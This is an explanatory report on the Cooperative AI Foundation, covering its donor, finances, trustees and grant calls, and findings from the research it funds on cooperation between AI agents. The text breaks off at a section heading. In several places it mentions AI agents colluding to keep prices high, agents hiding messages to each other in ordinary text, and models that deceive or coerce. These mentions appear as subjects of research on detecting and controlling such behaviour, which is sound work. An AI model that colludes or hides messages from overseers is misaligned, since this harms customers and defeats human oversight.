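# The Cooperative AI Foundation's research grants

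## What is the Cooperative AI Foundation, and who pays for it?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that pays for research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cooperate with each other and with people, and how that cooperation fails. It began in 2021 with a promise of $15 million from a single donor, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF makes grants to university researchers, supports doctoral students, and runs contests, summer schools and retreats. In 2024 it promised about £1 million in grants and had an average of six employees.

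### The problem it works on

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper that set out an agenda for the field, describes cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, "humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". An invented example illustrates why this can be hard. Two companies each run an AI agent that collects data from the same public server, and each agent can either pace its requests or flood the server. The numbers are the value of a day's work to each company, with agent A's owner listed first.

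| | B paces | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A floods | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A earns 4 by flooding and 3 by pacing. If B floods, A earns 1 by flooding and nothing by pacing. Flooding earns A more whatever B does, and B's owner can reason the same way. So both agents flood and each company earns 1, though each would have earned 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

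The case is also a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both companies prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would most like to flood while the other holds back. In chess the players' interests conflict completely, while two robots that only need to keep to the same side of a corridor have no conflict.

Repetition can help. Suppose each agent paces until the other floods, then floods forever. An agent that floods first gains 1 that day (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 on every later day (1 instead of 3), so pacing is worth it if the chance of meeting again each day is at least one in three. But this works only if the agents can recognise each other, notice a betrayal and believe that retaliation will follow, and nobody can assume that an AI system has those abilities.

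Testing the agents for safety one at a time would not reveal the problem either. When agent A is alone on the server, it floods the server, finishes early, harms nobody and does what its owner asked. Agent B passes the same test. When both run together, they overload the server for themselves and everyone else, though neither has malfunctioned or disobeyed. This is a multi-agent risk, a danger that arises from the interaction of several AI systems even if each is safe alone.

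Greater skill at cooperation can also do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns on its website that an AI system that understands others well can also deceive them, and that one able to commit itself to a promise can also commit itself to a threat. Two agents that work together to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the charity therefore described its aim as being able to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate".

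### A commentary and a pledge

CAIF's founders announced the foundation on 4 May 2021 in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The University of Waterloo's notice of the piece lists its six authors as Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. They complained that AI research had "long been steeped in a kind of methodological individualism", according to the extract in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*. Their example was self-driving vehicles, which were getting better at handling the natural world but were still poor at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. They asked for more research on cooperative games, norms and the social tools that support cooperation, and wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists.

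The money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), as Macroscopic Ventures then called itself. CERR's public reasons were brief. In the statement that the Cooperative AI Foundation posted on its first website, CERR described itself as a nonprofit for research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations" and declared its support for CAIF's mission. Why cooperation deserved $15 million more than some other branch of AI research, it did not explain. A later description goes further. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the donor works to reduce existential risks from conflict, and cooperative AI is one of its means. (Its other concerns include the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems themselves.)

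CERR started in 2019, and its wealth was volatile. According to earlier versions of the EA Forum entry, its equity was around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, most of it illiquid. By July 2022, when it changed its name to Polaris Ventures, it had around $200 million in assets. Its pledge to CAIF, announced in May 2021, equalled a third of its equity in late 2020 and about 4% of its equity in late May 2021.

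Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield, who had written the commentary, agreed to serve as trustees, along with Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The founders incorporated CAIF as a company on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation*. It became a registered charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance* entry.

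CAIF named its first grantees before it was registered as a charity. In its *Announcements*, it promised $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer was setting up at Carnegie Mellon University to develop game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. CERR promised the lab another $3 million directly. A further $200,000 was to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was about to join Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford, FLAIR. He worked mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers use rewards to train several AI agents that act in the same environment.

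### How the money arrives and where it goes

CAIF has called the pledge its "philanthropic endowment", which is misleading. An endowment is normally capital that a charity invests so it can spend the returns, but CAIF keeps its reserves in cash, and the donor tops them up once a year. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* lists £0 of endowment income for CAIF in every period from 2022 to 2024, and a total of £928 in investment income over the same time.

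These yearly tranches are part of a commitment that CAIF has reported in both pounds and dollars. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* gives £1,948,409 as that year's part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. The corresponding report for 2024 gives $3.0 million as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The two totals are the same at the exchange rate of late 2023, so the second is very probably the same commitment and not an increase.

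It is less clear how the $11.4 million relates to the original $15 million. CAIF booked £2.4 million in donations in the second half of 2022, roughly $2.9 million at the time, and adding that to the four-year sum gives about $14.3 million. The four-year commitment is therefore most likely the remainder of the 2021 pledge. If its first year was 2023, its last is 2026, which would make finding other funders more urgent. CAIF's advertisement for a chief executive lists "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. In 2024 the Macroscopic tranche made up more than 99% of CAIF's income.

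The table draws on the two sets of accounts. Its first row covers only six months, because CAIF moved the end of its financial year from June to December.

| Period | Income | Grants | Total spending | Reserves at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £12,750 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £1,811,577 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,028,238 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 |

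Most of the grants that CAIF labels "disbursals" in its accounts are awards, meaning money promised. Its accounting policy is to count a grant in the year it makes the offer, unless the grantee still has conditions to meet. A three-year project approved in December would count in full before the university had received any money.

In 2023 CAIF reported a deficit of £374,531, yet its cash rose by £3.4 million. This was partly because donations booked in 2022 reached the bank only in 2023. The other reason is that "accruals and deferred income" on its balance sheet rose from £5,400 at the end of 2022 to £1.5 million at the end of 2023. CAIF does not break this item down, but unpaid grants are the most likely explanation. If so, only about £0.8 million left CAIF's account in 2023, and about £2.0 million left it in 2024. Grantees may well have received more money in 2024 than in 2023, even though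 the table seems to show CAIF cutting back.

CAIF did commit less to new grants in 2024 than in 2023. In 2023 it made awards to eight universities, the largest being £392,695 to Stanford, and one of £10,000 to an individual. The 2024 awards went mainly to three universities (Michigan, Washington and Harvard), with £278,142 for a new PhD fellowship programme. CAIF had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if it received enough good proposals. It committed about a third less, and its reserves grew to £2.7 million. The trustees describe this as "way in excess" of their policy of holding about £150,000, so a lack of money was not what held back CAIF's grantmaking in 2024.

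Meanwhile, CAIF's spending on staff, events and other direct activities rose from £354,771 in 2023 to £683,843 in 2024, and grants fell from 77% to 59% of its total spending. An outside auditor approved the 2024 financial statements, but the audit opinion does not cover the trustees' account of CAIF's achievements in the same document, for which CAIF is the only source. CAIF has since filed accounts for 2025, according to the company listing *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

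### Who governs it

The trustees are unpaid. According to the 2024 accounts, they made the final decision on any grant above £50,000, down from a threshold of £200,000 a year earlier. Who sits on the board therefore matters to applicants, and most of the board changed in 2025.

Amodei resigned on 1 March. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, replaced Dafoe as chair on 15 May, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board the same day. On 6 June Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined. Graepel, who also co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, followed in October. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) reported that he had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of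 thinking.) It is unclear whether Horvitz is still a trustee. CAIF's website lists him, but Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a copy of the public register from May 2026, lists only Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton.

CAIF's board has always had links with AI companies. Dafoe and Graepel work at Google DeepMind and Horvitz is chief scientific officer of Microsoft, according to CAIF, and Amodei ran Anthropic while he was a trustee. CAIF's donor, Macroscopic, also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, according to the EA Forum entry. Such trustees are useful to a charity that wants its research to reach the leading laboratories, but they also mean that people employed by AI developers help decide which research on the dangers of AI an independent charity pays for.

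CAIF states in its 2023 and 2024 accounts that it had no related-party transactions, which are dealings between a charity and its trustees, their close relatives or organisations they control. This is reassuring about self-dealing in that narrow sense, but most of the ties in a small field fall outside the definition. For example, Conitzer and Foerster, whose laboratories benefited from the first two grants, are now among CAIF's advisers, who do not count as trustees. Clifton, an employee of the main donor, joined the board after the period covered by these accounts.

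From November 2023, managing director David Norman and research director Lewis Hammond jointly led CAIF's staff. CAIF then chose its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, to start in October 2026, while Hammond stayed on as research director. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. She had worked on strategy there for two years as it grew from dozens to hundreds of staff, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026). Her background is in public policy and building organisations rather than multi-agent research. That suits the board, which now wants CAIF to "accelerate and scale its efforts", as Hadfield put it.

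### A small funder among larger ones

CAIF awarded roughly $2.3 million in 2023 and $1.3 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in AI safety, has made single grants larger than either year's total. By mid-2025, its listed grants included $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, about four times what CAIF awarded in 2024, and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

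Manifund, where selected experts give away donors' money at their own discretion, is closer in size. Its regranting programme paid out $2.0 million in the cycle from spring 2025 to spring 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's donor, gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, and a yearly tranche for CAIF is about a tenth of that. Macroscopic now states, in Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, that it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments, so if CAIF stays small, a lack of donor money is unlikely to be the reason.

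CAIF's subject sets it apart. The Open Philanthropy grants listed alongside those two paid for work on what a single model can do, such as a dashboard of AI systems' biological capabilities and improvements to a mathematics benchmark. CAIF pays for research on what happens between agents, and for training people who want to study it. It overlaps most with other funders in bringing new researchers into AI safety. In 2024 it gave £54,544 to MATS, a mentoring programme, and £14,533 to the PIBBSS fellowship, both of which serve AI safety well beyond cooperative AI. In 2026 it took part in a joint call for proposals. Macroscopic is the funder whose interests in cooperative AI are most similar to CAIF's. It can support a laboratory through CAIF or, as it did at Carnegie Mellon, make the larger grant itself.

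## What does it fund, and how does it choose?

CAIF describes what it wants to fund most precisely in its 2025 call for proposals, which required applicants to place their project in at least one of eight research areas. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice to the university's researchers, lists these areas under CAIF's names. In the table, the examples for the first six areas follow CAIF's descriptions of the work it wanted, while the examples for the last two are illustrations.

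| Research area | A project that would fit |
|---|---|
| Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (high priority) | A test of how well leading AI models negotiate, which separates helpful uses of that skill from harmful ones |
| Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (high priority) | A study of which kinds of training make a model spiteful |
| Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents | A secure way for different companies' agents to make contracts with each other |
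| AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation | A tool that helps the parties to a climate negotiation find terms they would all prefer |
| Collusion | A method for detecting agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary text |
| Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties | A comparison of network structures, to find which ones let a single failure spread |
| Information Asymmetries and Transparency | A way for an agent to prove that it may sign a contract without revealing its owner's secrets |
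| Multi-Agent Security | A test of how an attack on one agent passes to the agents it works with |

The two high-priority areas cover capabilities, which are what a system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. In the example of the two agents on a shared server, an agent needs a capability to work out whether the other will retaliate. Whether it floods the server once it knows the other cannot retaliate depends on its propensities.

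Cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities can both help or harm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, many capabilities are dual-use, so CAIF preferred definitions and measures that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* includes vengefulness, spite and attachment to a particular idea of fairness among the propensities it names. CAIF also distinguished cooperativeness from altruism, and wanted propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some other agents are looking for someone to exploit. An agent that always paces its requests would gain its owner nothing against one that always sends a flood of them, so few companies would deploy it.

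### What falls outside the call

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, the call was for research only, not educational or advocacy projects. People with ideas for such projects could write to CAIF separately.

CAIF's tightest restriction is on who is cooperating with whom. It believes that the most important failures happen between agents with different objectives, so it prefers mixed-motive problems to fully cooperative ones, in which all the agents have the same objectives. It generally does not consider alignment work on getting one AI system to do what one person intends, which excludes much of mainstream AI safety research. Work on helping people cooperate to build AI does not normally qualify either, because CAIF is interested in what AI can do for cooperation.

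CAIF's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* extend the preference for mixed motives to methods, stating that CAIF does not expect to fund work in which agents share rewards. The server example shows why. If each agent's reward were the two companies' combined earnings, neither would gain by flooding, because the total is 6 when both agents pace, 4 when one floods and 2 when both do. But sharing rewards requires someone who controls how both agents learn, and two competing companies have no such overseer.

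In the same guidelines, CAIF warned specialists in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the subject of one of its first two grants, that it had rejected many proposals in the field because it doubted that the results would carry over to more complex settings and more advanced agents. It did not require applicants to use language models, but it expected those who worked with simpler systems to explain why their findings would generalise.

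CAIF also wanted to fund work on problems with very large stakes. Its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* gives as examples climate change, armed conflict, large-scale democracy and the design of institutions for a society full of AI agents. CAIF did not expect to fund work on self-driving cars unless they served as a test case for more general conclusions, although its founders had used them as an example in their 2021 *Nature* commentary.

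CAIF refuses to fund otherwise suitable projects if their contribution to certain risks outweighs their benefits. Opponent shaping, for instance, means acting to steer what another agent learns. An agent could use it to teach a rival either that cooperation is beneficial or to give in. CAIF therefore asks applicants in *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* to consider such risks. It is not clear how CAIF would measure the risks or the benefits.

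### Where the areas come from

The oldest source is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), whose lead author, Dafoe, became CAIF's first chair. The paper presented cooperative AI as a field of its own, more than the sum of existing work on game theory, multi-agent systems and human-machine interaction. It divided the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and called for research on the harms these abilities can cause, such as coercion and exclusion. The 2025 area on capabilities and the concern with dual use both come from this paper.

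Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is about how powerful AI systems might end up in catastrophic conflict and what would prevent it. Clifton, now a CAIF trustee, drew on theories of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Two common explanations are that each side has private information it cannot credibly share, and that neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. The areas on information asymmetries and on incentives (which includes commitments and contracts between agents) cover the same two problems. The interest in spite and vengefulness also fits this agenda better than it fits the broader hopes for cooperation in the 2020 paper.

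CAIF's own report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by its research director Lewis Hammond and colleagues, followed in February 2025. They sorted the dangers into three failure modes:

- Miscoordination: agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it, as when two robots meet in a corridor and both step to the same side.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as on the flooded server.
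- Collusion: agents cooperate when people do not want them to, for example to keep prices high.

The report also lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that make these failures more likely or more severe. Most of them closely match an area of the 2025 call.

| Risk factor | What it means | Nearest area in the 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, or cannot verify what others tell them | Information Asymmetries and Transparency |
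| Network effects | A small change in one part of a network affects the whole | Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour some behaviours, including harmful ones | Propensities |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions until the system becomes erratic | Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks |
| Commitment problems | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Incentivizing Cooperation |
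| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has | Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction between agents opens new routes of attack | Multi-Agent Security |

CAIF published the areas before the report, but it had finished much of the report in 2024, so it probably developed the two lists together. They differ on miscoordination, where agents share a goal but still fail. Miscoordination is one of the report's three main dangers, but CAIF's preference for mixed motives leaves little room for research on it.

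### From application to decision

CAIF rebuilt its selection process at the end of 2023. Its technical staff first read each application and decided whether to send it to outside reviewers. A Grantmaking Committee that included external advisers then recommended approval or rejection. The trustees made the final decision on larger grants, and the executive team (then the managing director and the research director) made it on smaller ones.

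The threshold above which trustees must approve a grant fell from £200,000 to £50,000, while the threshold for other spending stayed at £200,000, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts for 2023 and 2024. Of the twelve grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed by December 2024, seven were worth less than £200,000 and only one less than £50,000. Two executives would have decided on those seven under the old threshold, but only on the smallest under the new one, with the rest going to the board.

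In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation used this process for four deadlines, from January to October. It reports receiving a little over 350 applications and funding three, for £657,000 in total. It asked two more applicants, who wanted about £170,000 between them, to revise their proposals. The success rate was therefore under 1%, or about 1.4% counting both revisions as successes. The three grants came to 42% of the £1.57 million the foundation had been ready to commit to new research.

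A serious applicant had better odds than these. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), a large majority of the proposals were out of scope. CAIF gave no exact share, but if it was four fifths, about 70 proposals remained and roughly one in 25 of them succeeded, which is still a low rate for a funder with money left over.

### What CAIF changed for 2025

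CAIF had deliberately kept the 2024 call broad, and it blamed the shortfall on its own failure to explain what cooperative AI is and which work it valued most. No proposal won funding without conditions or revisions, and several applicants whom CAIF had rejected with encouragement did not apply again.

The process also took a lot of time. Staff tended to pass doubtful proposals on to the next stage, so reviewers spent time on applications with little chance. Staff also wrote detailed feedback for many rejected applicants, some of whom took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that CAIF would never have funded. Advisers were not always available, so the committee's membership changed from round to round and nobody was clearly accountable for its choices. At the trustees' prompting, CAIF had added a second committee stage from the third round to check the internal reviewers'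 decisions. Each committee stage added about a week.

For 2025, CAIF replaced the broad scope with the eight areas and their detailed guidance. Applicants now began with a pre-proposal of up to two pages, and only a small number went on to write a full proposal. They received reviewers' comments in time to respond and revise. CAIF cut rounds from four a year to two to make time for this, and stopped promising feedback to applicants it rejected at the first stage.

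CAIF also moved the final recommendations from the committee to its own staff. Advisers could still review the shortlist and the recommendations, and could add their own. The change makes decisions more consistent, since the same people see every round and can learn from their mistakes. But CAIF had originally used outside advisers to avoid the bias that comes from giving a few people all the power, and that bias is still a concern. Staff and trustees may not apply for grants. Advisers may, but external reviewers then play a larger part in the assessment.

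CAIF expected the new system to cut the resources it spent on early review by about 40%, but also to mistakenly reject a few more proposals. It acknowledged that this might seem odd for a funder short of good proposals, but argued that exceptional proposals are easy to recognise and that the time saved would help improve promising ones. The second claim is persuasive, since every successful proposal in 2024 had needed work. CAIF offered no data for the first, and a funder rarely learns what became of the proposals it rejected.

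The new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for projects of up to 12 months carried out mainly by one person. CAIF expected most applicants to be within two or three years of finishing a PhD, and it considered how far a grant would advance a promising researcher's career as well as the merits of the project. The standard track had no upper limit on the budget, but projects could last at most two years. On both tracks, anyone in the world could apply for £10,000 or more, with or without a doctorate or a university post. Indirect costs, which universities charge for buildings and administration, could add no more than 10% to the direct costs. Caltech warned its researchers that they would have to arrange with their division to account for the overhead Caltech required.

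Reviewers also considered whether a problem was tractable, whether the project might do harm, and whether someone else was likely to do very similar work soon anyway, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's selection criteria. Projects with commercial value tended to score badly on the last criterion, called neglectedness.

The first results of 2025 give the changes some support. In July, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) listed five grants it had not previously published and mentioned four more to come. Two of the five probably belong to the 2024 rounds. Adding a Harvard grant of $213,707 to that year's Michigan and Washington awards gives a total of about £657,000, and a New York University project with a start date in 2024 may be one of the two revised proposals. That leaves about seven new grants in roughly half a year, compared with three in all of 2024.

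The three of these grants with published amounts were small, at about £74,000, £50,000 and £29,000, so the number of grants may have risen faster than the money. One was a scoping study meant partly to raise awareness among diplomats, and it may not have come through the research call. The first early-career grant went to an associate professor, which suggests that CAIF interprets "early-career" generously. CAIF had most wanted to reduce unsuitable applications, but the list does not include application numbers, so it is unclear whether the clearer guidance deterred them.

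### The joint call of 2026

On 11 June 2026 CAIF and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, nearly three times what CAIF had awarded in 2023 and 2024 together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists the partners as Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in the lower tier and from $300,000 to $1 million in the upper one, for projects of one to two years.

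In Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company gave its reason for taking part: most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, while millions of agents from different organisations will soon be dealing with one another. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four clusters:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic simulations in which researchers can safely study many agents over long periods.
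- The science of agent networks: how the traits of single agents produce the behaviour of a whole population, including abilities that no member has alone.
- Agent infrastructure: stress tests and improvements for the systems that let agents identify themselves, build reputations and make binding commitments.
- Oversight and control: ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents that caused it and intervene.

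The funders put particular weight on the testbeds, because without them nobody can properly compare the methods from the other three clusters.

CAIF's *Multi-Agent Risks* report was one of three papers that inspired the joint call, but the call's scope is much narrower than that of CAIF's 2025 call. CAIF's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes AI that helps people cooperate with each other, which had been one of the eight areas. A researcher who wanted to build a tool for peace negotiations, for example, could apply to CAIF in 2025 but not to the joint call. *Out-of-Scope Topics* also rules out work that mainly makes agents better at cooperating and has no clear safety purpose. Simple games like the one with the two agents and the server do not qualify unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to advanced agents in realistic conditions. The partners said they left some subjects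 out because other programmes were pursuing them.

Applications had to fit the agenda and were judged on the usual criteria of scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, expertise and cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* also lists "philanthropic fit" as a criterion, meaning that applicants had to show why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem. For instance, a company has good reason to protect its own agents from attack, but much less reason to pay for research on failures that spread across everyone's agents.

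Schmidt Sciences managed the call and answered applicants' questions. For the projects it funds, it checks that foreign institutions have charitable status and usually pays in one-year instalments that depend on progress. Independent researchers could apply, but they had to find a nonprofit to manage the money before receiving any. Companies could take part only as partners.

CAIF, Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind did not state in their announcements how much each funder contributed. Given its reserves and yearly income, CAIF very probably contributed less than half. The partnership gives CAIF influence over far more research than it could pay for alone. It also adds to CAIF's ties with Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents and now sponsors research into their dangers.

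The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. As of 26 October, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had no post naming the recipients.

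## What have its research grants found?

By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had published 17 research grants, worth about $3.7 million in total. The table combines CAIF's December 2024 list with its July 2025 additions. CAIF's blog now dates the list 20 April 2026, so the table probably omits the four grants CAIF had not yet described and some later ones.

| Grantee | Institution | Amount | Years | Question |
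|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–25 | What game theory suits advanced AI agents? (FOCAL) |
| Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–23 | How can agents allow for each other's learning, and influence it? (FLAIR) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | $134,175 | 2023–24 | How well do agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners? (Melting Pot contest) |
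| Akbir Khan | University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Does opponent shaping work in more complex games? |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–25 | What is an intention, and how can agents signal one? |
| Wolfram Barfuss | Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–25 | When do learning agents begin to cooperate spontaneously? |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser, David Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | How can an agent that commits first lead others to cooperate? |
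| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–25 | How should an AI system serve a group whose members disagree? |
| Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How do people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another? |
| Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine | Washington, Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | How well do language models negotiate, deceive and cooperate? |
| Mithun Chakraborty, Michael Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | How can researchers measure an agent's cooperativeness? |
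| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | When do self-interested agents develop cooperative norms? |
| Eugene Vinitsky | New York University | $150,974 | 2024–25 | How can an agent adapt quickly to a new team? |
| Finale Doshi-Velez | Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–27 | Can AI help negotiators in humanitarian crises? |
| Mia Taylor | Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–26 | How do models acquire goals such as spite? |
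| Sophia Hatz | Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | 2025–26 | How can researchers measure an AI system's ability to coerce? |
| (no named researcher) | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | What risks do interacting agents pose to international peace? |

CAIF's figures for its grants do not always match. Cornell's grant is $123,682 on CAIF's list but £194,277 in its 2023 accounts. At the exchange rate implied by that year's Stanford award, the figure in the accounts is $247,364, exactly twice the listed amount. CAIF does not explain the difference in either place. In the 2024 accounts, the trustees put that year's three research grants at £657,000, but the awards to Harvard, Michigan and Washington in the notes add up to £678,818. Different exchange rates could explain this smaller gap.

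Tilli (2025) wrote for CAIF, in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, that many of the projects had not yet finished and that it was too early to draw conclusions about their long-term impact.

### Agents that resemble each other

In the example of the two agents on a shared server, each agent floods the server because its choice won't change the other's. This reasoning is weaker if both agents run on the same language model and tend to make the same decisions. Conitzer's laboratory, FOCAL, has studied when such similarity is enough for agents to cooperate.

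Theorists already knew that two programs can cooperate in a single encounter if each can read the other's source code. But companies rarely allow that, and a neural network would struggle to take in another network as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) instead gave each agent a single number measuring how much the two agents differ.

Their main example has the same payoffs as the server. Each agent picks a threshold and receives a report of the difference between the two thresholds, with a random error between 0 and 1 added. It paces only if the reported difference is no higher than its own threshold. If both agents pick 1, the reported difference never exceeds 1, so both pace and each company earns 3. Suppose agent A cuts its threshold to 0.9 to flood a little more often. The true difference is now 0.1, so A floods 20% of the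 time, but the higher reported difference also makes B flood 10% of the time. A gains 1 each time it floods and loses 3 each time B floods, so its average earnings fall from 3 to 2.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable number of this kind can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. But two agents that always flood are also in equilibrium, and randomly initialised agents trained against each other generally ended up in that equilibrium. Agents reached partial cooperation only when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

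Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which credits CAIF, Macroscopic Ventures and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. They told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the server game. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. When told how similar they were, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change by 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and stopped above that.

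A short calculation explains the general pattern. Suppose agent A thinks that if it switches from pacing to flooding, B will switch too with probability *b*. A's payoff from flooding is then 1 with probability *b* and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3*b*. This is less than the 3 it gets from pacing whenever *b* is above one third. (In the game that Kundu and colleagues used, cooperation has a lower payoff and the threshold is one half.) In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff and seldom by the welfare of both players, which fits this account. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to reason this way, because A's choice is evidence about B's choice but does not cause it.

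The similarity score is a weak point because models may act on it even when it is meaningless. When the researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An operator could exploit this by attaching a false score to an agent that always defects. Models also tended to overrate their similarity to others. After reading each other's explanations on a hard exam, they judged each other very similar even though their answers often differed.

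Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon with a CAIF fellowship, has compared other ways to make cooperation pay. In *CoopEval*, six language models played the same games under different rules. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports the results on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation:

| Rule | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | A single encounter | 0.072 |
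| Reputation | Agents see how a new partner treated others | 0.321 at best |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Agents may let a third party choose for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Agents may agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.801 |

The server example shows why contracts work. If both companies agree that whoever floods pays the other 2, flooding against an agent that paces earns 2 instead of 4, and pacing against one that floods earns 2 instead of 0. Pacing is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. In theory all four rules can sustain cooperation, so they differ in how easily the models can use them. Tewolde suggests that the new incentives are explicit in a contract, while with reputation an agent has to work out what a partner's history means. He tested only one or two versions of each rule and does not regard the ranking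 as final.

### Learning in large groups

Barfuss's project at Bonn studies large groups of learning agents, rather than pairs in which each agent can watch the other. Nobody has designed these agents to cooperate, and the project examines how the group and its members change each other. He uses public-goods games, which economists also use to study climate policy. For example, five agents hold 10 coins each and can put them into a pot. The total in the pot is tripled and split equally among all five. If all contribute, each ends up with 30 coins. An agent that keeps its coins while the others contribute ends up with 34, so an agent that learns only from its own rewards will tend to stop contributing.

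CAIF lists *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, a perspective article in *PNAS*, as an output of the grant. It reports no new experiment. Barfuss and his co-authors argue that complexity scientists and researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning need each other's work. Complexity scientists understand how cooperation spreads through large populations but usually model the individuals crudely, while reinforcement learning researchers build capable individuals in simulations that need a lot of computing power and are hard to interpret. The article is best read as a research plan for the field, and its value depends on whether others take it up.

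### The fishing test

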